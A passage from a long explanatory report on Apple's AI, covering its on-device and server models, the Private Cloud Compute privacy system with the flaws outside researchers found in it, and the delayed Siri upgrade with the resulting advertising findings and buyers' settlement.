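A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The phone stores these lists so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The store, known as the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up memory that the model also needs.

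To save space, the 2025 model produces keys and values only in the first 62.5% of its layers. The remaining 37.5% reuse those from the end of the first group. In a hypothetical 40-layer model where each layer stores 1,024 bytes per token, the cache of keys and values for a 4,096-token text would take up about 168 MB. If only 25 of the layers stored anything, it would take up about 105 MB, or 37.5% less.

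Sharing also saves time because the phone can skip the last 15 layers, which have nothing to store, while it reads the request. According to the report, this cuts the time before the first token by about 37.5% as well. At the 2024 speed, that would shorten the wait for a 1,000-token email thread from 0.6 seconds to under 0.4.

These methods save memory and time, but they don't make the model more capable. To do that, Apple trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens and expanded a copy of it into a larger model with 64 groups of specialised parameters. It then retrained the small model on the last tenth of the data to imitate the larger model's predictions. Apple says it doesn't use its customers' private personal data or interactions to train these models.

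### Twenty billion parameters on a phone

Apple's two on-device models from 2026 are AFM 3 Core, which still has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up 5 GB, far too much of a phone's memory to set aside for one program.

Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only part of it into memory. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that many of its parameters are divided into groups, called experts, that it uses only for some inputs. It uses between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the task. *Paging the Experts* (2026), a study of running a model from flash storage on an iPhone, describes earlier work that also used flash storage, but moved less data and read it in larger blocks.

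Most models of this type choose new experts for every token, which wouldn't work here because flash is so much slower than memory. Suppose flash delivers 3 GB per second and each change of experts requires loading 0.25 GB. Each change would then take 83 milliseconds, and changing experts for every token would limit the model to 12 tokens a second. Apple's model chooses its experts when it reads the request and chooses again only occasionally while writing. Simon measured a change about every 32 tokens, which would reduce the average delay in this example to less than 3 milliseconds per token. A large share of the experts also stay in memory permanently. The disadvantage is that the model can't choose the best experts for each word.

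Core Advanced needs at least 12 GB of memory. An Apple employee listed the supported devices in Apple's *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a forum thread from June, before the company announced its autumn phones:

- iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max
- iPads with an M4 chip or later, and Macs with an M3 or later, if they have at least 12 GB of memory
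- Apple Vision Pro with the M5 chip

All other devices that support Apple Intelligence run AFM 3 Core. Until 2026, every supported device used the same on-device model. The difference is modest so far. According to TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing*, owners of phones with 8 GB of memory, such as the basic iPhone 17, still get Siri AI, and Apple has named only two features that they miss: the expressive voices and the more accurate dictation. Apple could reserve more features for the larger model later. The larger model also takes up more storage, which owners who are short of space may well notice. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* that Apple Intelligence now needs up to 14 GB on the newer phones, instead of 8 GB.

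### Apple's own evaluations

Apple relies mainly on human graders to evaluate its models. For the 2024 summaries, graders scored 750 responses for each type of summary on five qualities. A summary was "good" only if it did well on all five and "poor" if it failed on any one. Apple found that its model with adapters did better overall than a comparable model. It also acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", and roughly the same thing happened to news headlines six months later.

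In 2025 graders compared answers from Apple's models and rival models side by side, on tasks that included summarising, coding, mathematics and creative writing. They generally preferred the on-device model to Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found it competitive with two somewhat larger models, Qwen-3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The report also gives scores on three standard tests, MMLU, MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU) and MGSM (school mathematics problems in several languages).

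| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device, 16 bits | 67.8 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| Apple on-device, 2 bits | 64.4 | not given | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.1 | 66.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 56.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 57.8 | 50.9 | 77.8 |

The table overstates how well the model performs on the phone, because every score in Apple's row matches the one it gives for the model before compression. The 2-bit version that people use scores below Qwen-2.5-3B on MMLU. Qwen would also score lower at 2 bits, so it is fair to conclude that Apple's model was about as good as others of its size. Apple also says that the model beat Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but its own table contradicts this. Apple's server model did worse against its rivals. It scored 80.20 on MMLU, compared with 84.88 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is of comparable size,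 and 85.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then a year old.

In June 2026, Apple published results comparing its new models only with its own earlier technology. In-house graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 on-device model on 45.6% of requests and the older model on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. The main server model won by 64.7% to 8.7%. Graders preferred Core Advanced's dictation to the previous system's by 44.7% to 17.6%, and its voice scored 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87. These results are good evidence of progress, especially on the servers, but they don't show how far Apple still is from its competitors. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged Apple's models "vastly behind" the leading ones on benchmarks.

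### Independent tests

Simon tested Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory in October 2026. He measured it from the outside because Apple's licence forbids taking the software apart. The file holding the 20 billion parameters was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters occupied 2.0 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class occupied about 15 GiB. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open version he ran, but it ranked last in mathematics among the four models he compared.

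In June, Saleem, a writer for the technology site Wccftech, reported tests in which Apple's models also used half as much energy per token as other models running on the graphics processor. Lower energy use matters for AI that people aren't supposed to notice, because a hot phone or a drained battery would draw their attention.

The small benchmark *fmbench · Apple Foundation Models* tested Apple's on-device model on 52 tasks. The model picked the right tool for a request in all 14 cases and was 97% accurate at extracting details from text into a fixed format. An app needs both skills to turn a message about dinner on Friday into a calendar entry. The model did much worse on five arithmetic problems, getting two right and two wrong. In one, it answered 66.67 instead of 53.31. The safety filter blocked the fifth problem.

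The exact scores mean little because one test had only 52 tasks and the other only 20 problems. But they are consistent with each other and with Apple's developer guide, which, according to Simon, advises against using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning.

### Which requests go to a server

The on-device model is also a poor source of facts. The 2025 report says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". The model's 3 billion parameters have to fit everything it learned about grammar, word meanings and the world into 0.75 GB, which leaves little room for facts such as the population of Bolivia or the side effects of a drug. TNW's *Apple's new chief executive is a hardware engineer* (2026) puts the Gemini-based system that answers some of Siri's requests at 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 300 GB even at 2 bits each.

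The on-device model also can't take in much text at once. Its limit of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, has to cover both the request and the answer. A developer in the same forum thread gave the limit for Apple's server model as 32,000 tokens. Unlike a frontier model, the model on the phone can't reliably answer questions about a long report, write and correct a program, or work through a problem in many steps.

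Apple (2026) says that the index Siri AI uses to find messages, files and other items works entirely on the device. The phone can therefore pick out a few relevant emails from thousands before any language model processes them. If the question is simple, the on-device model may be able to answer it using those emails.

Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, the server system that Apple built to process data without keeping it. Apple's *Foundation Models*, a guide for developers, recommends a server model when a task needs more reasoning or more text. Apple has three of its own there:

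- AFM 3 Cloud handles most server requests.
- ADM 3 Cloud creates and edits images.
- AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable, is for complex reasoning and tasks that require a series of actions. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

Whether a request leaves the phone therefore depends on how difficult it is, regardless of how sensitive the data is. Turning a shopping list into reminders is easy enough to do on the device. A 40-page medical report is far more private, but it's too long for the on-device model unless an app splits it into pieces, so a question about the whole report would normally have to go to a server.

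## Private Cloud Compute and what it guarantees

A server that answers a question about a 40-page medical report has to read the report. Apple avoided this problem in landmark search by using homomorphic encryption, which was practical because comparing a photo with a list takes fairly simple arithmetic. A language model does billions of calculations for every token. In *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's plans, the security company Trail of Bits concluded that homomorphic encryption did not yet scale to such models, so Apple needed access to unencrypted data. The phone can still encrypt a request on its way to the server, which protects it from eavesdroppers but not from whoever runs the server.

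Most cloud AI companies promise to handle users' data properly. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the paper that introduced the system in June 2024, explains why such promises are weak even when the company means them. An update may accidentally start recording sensitive data without anyone outside the company knowing. An engineer fixing an outage may copy users' data while making a backup, and criminals try to steal engineers' passwords to get the same access. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, asked whether a private AI service is one that makes a promise about data or one that is technically limited in what it can do with it, and Apple set out to build the second kind.

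### The five requirements

Apple's paper set five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees: technology enforces the limits, and privacy doesn't depend on any outside component that nobody can analyse.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
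- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen person without attacking the whole system, which Apple would probably notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can examine the software and confirm that Apple's servers run the same software they examined.

Without verifiable transparency, users would have to take Apple's word for everything else on the list.

### The path of a request

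When someone asks for a summary of a long email from a lawyer, the device first decides whether its own model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues tested this on a 2025 version of macOS in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). The Mac proofread and rewrote text itself, but it used Apple's servers to summarise an email on request or suggest a reply. It didn't tell the user which it had chosen, and no setting restricted it to local models. The researchers also wrote that all of a user's emails go to a server once Apple Intelligence is switched on, but that seems to be wrong, because their own results list automatic inbox summaries as local.

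If the device needs a server, it has to show that it is entitled to use one without revealing whose device it is. It does this with tokens that Apple has signed without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. A toy version uses multiplication:

- The phone chooses a serial number, 5, disguises it by multiplying by a secret 3, and sends Apple 15.
- Apple signs the number by multiplying by its own secret, 7, and returns 105.
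- The phone divides by 3 and gets 35, which is the signed form of 5.

When a phone later presents 5 and 35, Apple can tell that the signature is genuine. But Apple has never seen either number before, so it doesn't know which phone it signed them for. This toy example is unsafe because anyone who sees 15 and 105 can work out the 7, so real signatures use much harder arithmetic. In Apple's system, the phone gets a longer-lasting token, then exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request.

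Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, then offers the phone a group of servers that are likely to be free. Each server provides an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. The statement includes a measurement, a short code calculated from the software. Changing even one character of the software changes the measurement. The phone looks for the measurement in a public log, which Apple can add entries to but can't remove them from without detection. If a server's measurement isn't there, the phone won't send it anything.

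The phone encrypts the email so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it. Apple designed the servers' security chips never to release the decryption keys they hold. As in landmark search, the encrypted data then travels through another company's relay. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names Cloudflare and Fastly among the operators. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't read the email, and it doesn't pass the address on to the server that can. As Dittmar and colleagues pointed out, this protection holds only as long as Apple and the relay's operator don't exchange information about addresses.

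One of the servers decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. In case the deletion misses something, the server also periodically recycles the memory that handles users' data. Each time it restarts, it generates a new random encryption key for its storage and does not keep the old one, so nobody can read anything left there. It has no general logging system and can send out only the kinds of operating data Apple specified in advance.

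### Three tests

These steps give different protection against a dishonest Apple employee, a hacker who takes over a server, and a court that orders Apple to hand over a user's requests.

| Step | Dishonest employee | Hacked server | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous token | Can't look up whose request it is | Hacker can't pick a victim by account | Apple can't search for a named person's requests |
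| Check against the log | Can't secretly install altered software | Phones refuse a server whose measurement is not in the log | Apple can't comply by installing unlisted software |
| Encryption to approved servers | Network staff see only scrambled data | One server can decrypt only a small share of requests | Recorded network traffic is unreadable |
| Relay | Can't match a request to an address | Hacker can't pick a victim by address | The court would need records from two companies |
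| Deletion | Has no stored requests to browse | Hacker gets only requests in progress | Apple has no past requests to hand over |

All of this assumes that the system works as Apple describes, and even then there are gaps. If an employee got malicious software approved, signed and added to the log, it would pass the phone's check. But the log would at least keep a permanent record of the software, which is the sort of evidence Morris's rule calls for.

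A hacker could exploit a bug in Apple's genuine software while it is running. The measurement would stay the same, so phones would still trust the server, and the hacker could read any requests that reached it. Apple limits the damage by having each phone encrypt its request for only some of the servers. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted for 20 of them, one hacked server could decrypt 0.2% of requests, and the hacker couldn't choose whose.

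A court order is the hardest case. Apple can't produce data it hasn't kept, but a court might order it to change the software so that the servers keep data from then on. The servers don't know who sent a request, but altered software could search the text for a name and save only the matches. Apple would have to list the new version in the log, and researchers could discover the change by examining the software. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, unless a related software update comes out sooner, so a court-ordered change could run for weeks before any outsider could examine it. Whether a court could lawfully demand such a change would vary by country.

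### What outsiders can check

Apple opened the system to all researchers in October 2024, after giving auditors and a few selected researchers early access. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a test environment that runs the server software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can download each published version, confirm that the log is consistent, send requests to demonstration models and test changes to the software. Apple also published the source code for some of the parts that matter most for security.

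Apple also offered rewards for finding security flaws. In 2024 the maximum was $1 million, for a remote attack that let someone run any code on a server with any permissions. Gaining access to a user's request data outside the protected system could earn up to $250,000, and finding an accidental disclosure could earn up to $50,000.

This is far more than a typical cloud service allows, but checking the software is still slow. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple hasn't published all the source code and that its builds aren't reproducible. Researchers therefore can't compile the code themselves and check that the result exactly matches the file Apple's servers run. They have to analyse the finished program instead, from which Apple has removed the names that programmers gave its parts.

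Measuring the software also can't rule out tampering with the hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it at the factory, and an outside observer monitors the later checks at the data centre. Users can't repeat any of these steps themselves. Every three months, Apple publishes reports from an independent auditor who examines how the company prepares and protects its servers. The auditor offers no assurance about the AI services themselves, including what the model does with an email.

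### What researchers have found

The main findings published up to November 2026 include several flaws, but none of the researchers reported reading an actual user's request on Apple's servers.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol but that the servers check tokens less strictly than they should. The servers accepted tokens moved from one Mac to another, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have caught a mismatched pair. They accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times. They also ignored a missing signature on the longer-lasting token, even though the published source code includes a check for it.

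These lapses are mostly Apple's problem, because it may serve people who aren't entitled to the service. Another finding affects users more directly, because each one-time token comes with a number that can link it to the longer-lasting token. Anyone who had both tokens and the number could tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request receives all three, which makes the risk small. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

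The unchecked signature also suggests that researchers need to know how Apple has configured the servers, as well as what the source code allows. Zhou and colleagues found a setting in the code that lets a request through even when the token fails the check.

Zhou and colleagues also showed that anonymity has a drawback. Malicious software on a Mac could copy the tokens and send them to another Mac, provided the owner clicked "Allow" on a system prompt. The thief could then use Apple's servers, and this use counted against the owner's daily allowance. If the thief used it up, the owner saw only a message that Apple Intelligence was currently unavailable. The attack didn't expose the owner's requests. But Apple couldn't tell the thief from the owner, because it had designed the servers not to identify users, and the owner had no way to cancel the stolen tokens. Apple paid a reward and moved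 the tokens to better-protected storage in macOS 26.2. The researchers considered this a partial fix, and Apple was working on further patches when the paper came out in April 2026.

A more serious flaw was in the program that sets up a server when it starts. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an account of the discovery by the security company Sentry, explains that an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full system privileges. The attacker could then redirect operating data, including data about the model's work, to another machine. One check that might have stopped this was an empty function in the published source code. Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder and chief technology officer, $150,000 for the discovery (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

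Selmanaj found the flaw in Apple's test environment, which is good evidence that opening the software to outsiders works. It is also evidence that the log has limits. The flawed program was Apple's own, so a phone could not have detected the danger by checking that the program was in the log. An outsider would have had trouble supplying a server's configuration, so the flaw was probably most useful to a dishonest employee, whom the ban on privileged access is meant to stop.

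### Identity and behaviour

In November, Husain and Nguyen (2026) raised a more general objection in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They studied Apple Reference Image, which certifies that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. To do this, the phone sends the complete raw photo to Private Cloud Compute, which has to process it unencrypted. An attestation identifies the program that handles the photo, but it doesn't prove that the program keeps no copy of the photo afterwards.

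The researchers built a small imitation of the system with two servers. Both servers resized photos, and the researchers put both servers' measurements in their own approved log. For 27 photos, the servers returned identical files and passed the same checks. But one of them also secretly ran a training step on a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photo and kept some of the results, about 48 KB per photo. When the researchers removed that server's measurement from the log, the client rejected the server, which showed that the checks were working.

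The researchers recovered every small picture almost perfectly from the saved numbers. In the simple network they used, the training step multiplies each pixel value by the same factor and produces both the results and the factor itself. Dividing the results by the factor gives the original values. If the saved numbers are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 and the factor is 0.2, for example, the pixel values are 3, 1 and 4. The method wouldn't work as well on every network, or on training results that mix many photos together.

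Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this, and their imitation left out important defences. Their dishonest server could save files to ordinary storage, whereas Apple's servers lose their storage key at every restart and restrict what data can leave. The dishonest server also had a different measurement from the honest server, so on Apple's system researchers would eventually be able to inspect it. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how easily Apple could cheat, but it does establish that the phone's automatic check is only as reliable as the human inspection behind it. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple forbid learning from the photos, switch off permanent storage and outside connections unless auditors have approved them, and disclose everything it retains.

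### What users still have to trust

Apple designed the system's original chips, certifies the servers, approves the software and writes the phone software that does all the checking. Public inspection makes cheating riskier for Apple, but someone who thinks Apple would build a back door into its own chips has little reason to feel safer. Requests that go to Google's data centres also depend on other companies' chips, though the same five requirements apply.

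The anonymity provided by the relay also has limits. An email from a lawyer probably contains the client's name, so if someone managed to read it, the relay wouldn't do much to protect the client's identity.

In 2024, Apple promised to delete a user's data once it had returned the response, but that no longer describes every case. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's security guide. It includes an agent for longer conversations, which uses a persistent connection and keeps "bounded cross-request state", meaning a limited memory from one request to the next. A conversation needs some memory, and the limit may be strict. The table of contents also includes an arrangement in which servers check other servers on the phone's behalf, so the phone no longer checks every machine itself.

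Privacy doesn't make the answers better, just as it didn't prevent the false news headlines. Dittmar and colleagues tested the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026, before Apple released the models it built with Google, so their results don't apply to those newer models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the leading Gemini model did between 16.7% and 22.8% better than Apple's. On harder questions in engineering, physics and chemistry, Apple's model sometimes got stuck in a loop, and the user would typically have waited 22 seconds without getting an answer.

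Private Cloud Compute protects only the requests that Apple's own system handles. If a user sends a question to ChatGPT through Siri, OpenAI's servers process it under OpenAI's rules. Private Cloud Compute's log, data deletion and ban on staff access don't apply there.

### Similar systems from other companies

Apple didn't invent the basic technology, which is called confidential computing. It uses hardware to isolate a program and its data from other software on the same machine, and to prove to a remote user which program is running, a process called attestation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM, along with the Intel and AMD chip features that make this isolation possible. Apple acknowledged in its 2024 paper that Intel and Amazon already had forms of attestation.

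Most of these products are components for businesses, so a company that wants to offer private AI to the public still has to add the anonymous tokens, the relay, the public log and the deletion. The products also usually protect a customer's program from the owner of a rented machine, which is a slightly different problem. IronCore Labs, a data security company, said Apple's design was effectively a confidential computing environment, "though it isn't, really". Apple owned the machines in its original system, so it could design all the software on them for privacy and publish it for inspection, instead of protecting one sealed compartment.

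The closest equivalent is Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on its own chips. Like Apple's system, it uses a relay that hides the user's address. Anyone with a suitable Mac could study Apple's server software, but Google's users at first depended mainly on a review by one security firm, NCC Group, which confirmed that the design met strict privacy guidelines. Google called this a foundational step and promised more ways for outsiders to verify the system. With documents and help from Google's engineers, NCC Group (2025) examined, among other things, whether a crash could expose private data. It noted limits on how thoroughly it had covered several components, including the relay and the log.

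Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, claims that nobody had previously combined the industry's components into a comprehensive private AI system that could operate worldwide. Google could reasonably object, because seven months earlier it had launched Private AI Compute on infrastructure that it says can handle millions of queries a second. Apple's claim is defensible only if a "comprehensive" system must let outsiders inspect its software, which is where Apple most clearly led Google.

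## The Siri upgrade Apple announced in 2024 and could not deliver

Apple showed a much more capable Siri at its developer conference in June 2024, where it also introduced Private Cloud Compute. The new Siri did not reach users until September 2026. In between, Apple advertised it, delayed it, redesigned it and agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by people who had bought phones while the advertisements were running. Critics of Ternus's view of AI rely heavily on this episode.

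### What Apple showed and advertised

The new Siri was going to have three abilities that classic Siri lacked. Apple (2024) gave examples of each in its announcement:

- Personal context: a user could ask for the podcast that Jamie recommended, and Siri would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email.
- Onscreen awareness: when a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card.
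- Actions inside apps: the user could ask Siri to send Saturday's barbecue photos to Malia, and Siri would do it.

In the most ambitious example, the user would ask when their mother's flight was landing. Siri would find the flight details on the phone and check them against live flight tracking.

These examples fit Ternus's idea of unnoticed AI because they are everyday errands, and nobody needs to know what kind of software runs them. Apple was less clear about timing. The main text of the announcement described the three abilities in the future tense, but a picture caption said Siri "can now" take hundreds of new actions. A note at the end said some features would arrive over the next year.

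Apple delivered part of the new Siri on time. Craig Federighi, its head of software, gave the details a year later in a Wall Street Journal interview, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025). He said Apple had spent about eight minutes of a 100-minute presentation on Siri and had since shipped what it showed in four of them. Users could now type to Siri, and it was better at understanding them when they stumbled over their words, following a conversation and answering questions about Apple's products. The other four minutes covered the abilities listed above.

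According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026), Apple promoted the smarter Siri in advertisements and videos when the iPhone 16 came out in September 2024, and ran them for several months before withdrawing them. Joswiak, the head of marketing, made the campaign sound smaller. He told Stern that Apple ran "one round" of an advertisement with the actor Bella Ramsey in October, when it still expected to deliver the features by the end of the year. He may have meant only that advertisement, while MacRumors was describing the whole campaign.

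### The delay

Federighi told Spoonauer (2025), in *Apple WWDC Interview*, that Apple had hoped to release the features by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Instead, Apple postponed them indefinitely on 7 March 2025 (MacTech, 2026) and withdrew the advertisements. "It's going to take us longer than we thought," the company said in a statement that Peters (2025) quoted in *Craig Federighi confirms Apple's first attempt at an AI Siri wasn't good*.

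At its conference that June, Apple promised the features "in the coming year", and later confirmed that this meant 2026. Federighi and Joswiak then gave several interviews to explain what had gone wrong.

### Commands and language models

Classic Siri turned speech into text, matched the text to one of a fixed list of commands and filled in the details. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched the timer command, with ten minutes as the duration. A system like this is fast and predictable but can do only what engineers have prepared it to do. The question about the mother's flight doesn't match any single command, because answering it requires searching the user's messages, then looking up the flight, then combining the results.

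Engineers can't prepare every combination of commands because there are too many. An assistant with 100 commands has 10,000 possible sequences of two and a million of three. Most would be useless, but nobody could know beforehand which ones people would ask for.

Follow-up questions cause trouble for a similar reason. Suppose someone asks about the weather in Paris and then says "And on Friday?" The second question contains no command and no city, so the assistant can answer it only if engineers have programmed it to carry those details over. Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, said in Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* in September 2026 that Siri could seem to forget what a conversation was about even when it had recognized the words correctly, because Apple had built it for a very different era of AI.

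Mrkšić was the first person hired at VocalIQ, which Apple bought to make Siri more conversational, according to HumanX, a conference where he spoke. So Apple had recognised the problem long before ChatGPT existed. Mrkšić now runs PolyAI, which sells voice assistants to businesses, so he has some interest in describing the older approach as obsolete. But his diagnosis is common, and it applies to other companies too. iPhone in Canada's *Ex-Apple Engineer Explains How Siri Fell Behind in AI Race* (2023) reported that Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa had all changed little in the 12 years since Siri's launch.

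A language model handles unexpected wording much better, because a request doesn't have to match a prepared phrase. It can also work out a sequence of steps that no engineer specified. But its behaviour is harder to predict. A command system usually reports when it can't interpret a request, while a language model may do the wrong thing without indicating a problem.

### The design that Apple dropped

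Apple first tried to merge Siri's existing system with new language models. iClarified's *Tim Cook Rallies Staff on AI* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report on a staff meeting that August, quoted Federighi as saying that Apple had wanted a "hybrid architecture". This was reasonable, since the old system already handled timers and phone calls, and Apple wouldn't have had to replace software that hundreds of millions of devices were using.

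A hybrid can give the wrong result even when each half works correctly on its own, because the two halves have to work together. Suppose a user asks for a reminder to leave an hour before a flight lands. The language model finds the landing time and passes it to the old system, which sets the reminder. If the user then says "Make it two hours", the software has to choose which half handles the change. The old system controls the reminder, but only the language model has the information that the hour was counted back from the landing.

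Former Apple executives told the Financial Times, in a passage quoted by the technology writer Siegler, that joining the technologies had led to bugs. They said companies such as OpenAI had avoided the problem by building their voice assistants from scratch.

Federighi gave his fullest account to Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. He said Apple had a first version working before the 2024 conference and was highly confident of delivering it. The conference videos showed that version. Apple then spent months making it work with more apps and improving its search, but couldn't get the quality high enough. In the spring of 2025, Apple moved to a second version, which used one design for everything Siri does.

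Ulanoff asked whether this meant rebuilding Siri completely. Federighi said no, and described the first version as "sort of half of" the second. His remarks to the staff in August help explain that description. Apple apparently kept the newer half of the hybrid and extended it to the jobs the old command system had been doing.

Before the interview, Ulanoff guessed that the delay was mostly due to a conflict between ambitious AI and Apple's privacy principles. Federighi attributed the delay to reliability problems and didn't mention any such conflict. If Federighi was right, the delay is weak evidence that privacy holds back Apple's AI. Privacy may still have contributed, because Apple prefers small models on the phone partly for privacy, and small models may have made reliability harder to achieve.

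### Why four good steps can make a poor assistant

Federighi told Stern that the first version worked but became unreliable "off the beaten path". People can ask Siri for almost anything, and the answer may depend on what is on their phones. Apple has not disclosed its error rate, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly small errors add up in these conditions.

To say when the mother's flight lands, the assistant has to do four things:

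- understand the question, including who "Mom" is
- find the right message among thousands
- extract the correct flight number and date from it
- look up the flight and report its arrival time.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, regardless of how the others went, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Nearly one answer in five would be wrong, even though each part looks good when engineers test it separately. The table shows what this would mean for someone who makes five such requests a day.

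| Success rate of each step | Success rate of all four | One failure about every |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | day |
| 98% | 92% | 2.6 days |
| 99% | 96% | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 50 days |

Engineers would have to cut the error rate of each step from 5% to 0.1% to go from a failure every day to one every 50 days. Real steps aren't fully independent, because a later step can sometimes catch an earlier mistake, for instance when the airline has no flight with that number. But some requests need more than four steps.

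The same arithmetic explains how a company can film an honest demonstration of a product that isn't ready. If a request works 81% of the time and the crew films it three times, the chance of at least one good take is more than 99%. The presenters also choose the question and the messages on the phone, so they can stick to cases the software handles well. Stern asked whether the 2024 demonstration had been "vaporware", meaning a product that exists only in announcements. Federighi said that Apple had filmed real software with a real language model, which could be true even if the assistant would have failed its users every day.

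Mistakes also matter more once an assistant can act. If it sends the barbecue photos to the wrong Malia, the user may not be able to get them back. A failure rate that would be tolerable in photo search might be unacceptable in an assistant with access to someone's messages.

### New managers for Siri

John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, lost responsibility for Siri because of the delay. In March 2025 Tim Cook gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had created the Vision Pro headset, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Apple's Siri*. Rockwell would report to Federighi, while Giannandrea kept Apple's other AI work for the time being. Robby Walker, then the head of Siri, reportedly called the delays "ugly", especially after Apple marketed the features so heavily.

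The change put Siri under Federighi, who ran the operating systems, which made sense because the assistant has to work inside other apps. In August he told the staff that the new leadership had supercharged the work, though he was not a neutral judge, having gained control of Siri himself. He also promised "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned", and 9to5Mac's *Apple exec says Siri will get 'much bigger upgrade than we envisioned'* noted that the meeting was partly a pep talk. When Apple showed the rebuilt assistant in June 2026, The Decoder found that its abilities largely covered what the company had demonstrated in 2024.

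### The advertising watchdog

In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that reviews advertisements and whose recommendations are voluntary, published its findings on Apple's advertising of Apple Intelligence. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) explains that Apple had put the words "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of many features, including custom emoji, image generation and the connection to ChatGPT. None of these was available when the iPhone 16 went on sale, and Apple released them in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The division found that Apple's footnotes were neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim to correct the impression that the features were already available.

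The three missing Siri abilities appeared under the same heading, but the division never ruled on them. During the inquiry, Apple told the division that the abilities would be late, changed the marketing and permanently withdrew a video called "More Personal Siri". The division then treated the claims about those abilities as if it had recommended that Apple drop them. Its findings therefore cover only features that arrived a few months late. Apple disputed the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

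The division can't fine anyone, but lawyers for iPhone buyers quoted its findings in their amended complaint, as Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes.

### The buyers' lawsuit

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California in March 2025, and the court later combined his case with others. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had advertised features that didn't exist and that they had paid too much for their iPhones as a result. Apple agreed to settle in December 2025, and the terms became public in May 2026. The settlement covers about 37 million iPhones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, excluding those bought for resale. The eligible models are the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and all iPhone 16 models.

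The buyers' lawyers estimated the damage with a consumer survey, which suggested that the promised Siri features had raised the price people would pay by 5.5%. At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion for all 37 million phones. The $250 million settlement is about 11% of that total. The survey was evidence for the buyers' side, and no court tested it. The value of one feature is also hard to isolate, because people buy a phone for many reasons, including its camera and battery.

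According to Loeb & Loeb, Apple's defences were that it had disclosed from the start that features would arrive over time, that it had shipped many of them, and that people had other reasons to buy an iPhone. It also argued that any damage disappears once the company delivers the feature. That argument would have become more useful to Apple in September 2026, when it released the new Siri. But by then, someone who bought an iPhone 16 on the first day had owned it for two years, a large part of a phone's useful life.

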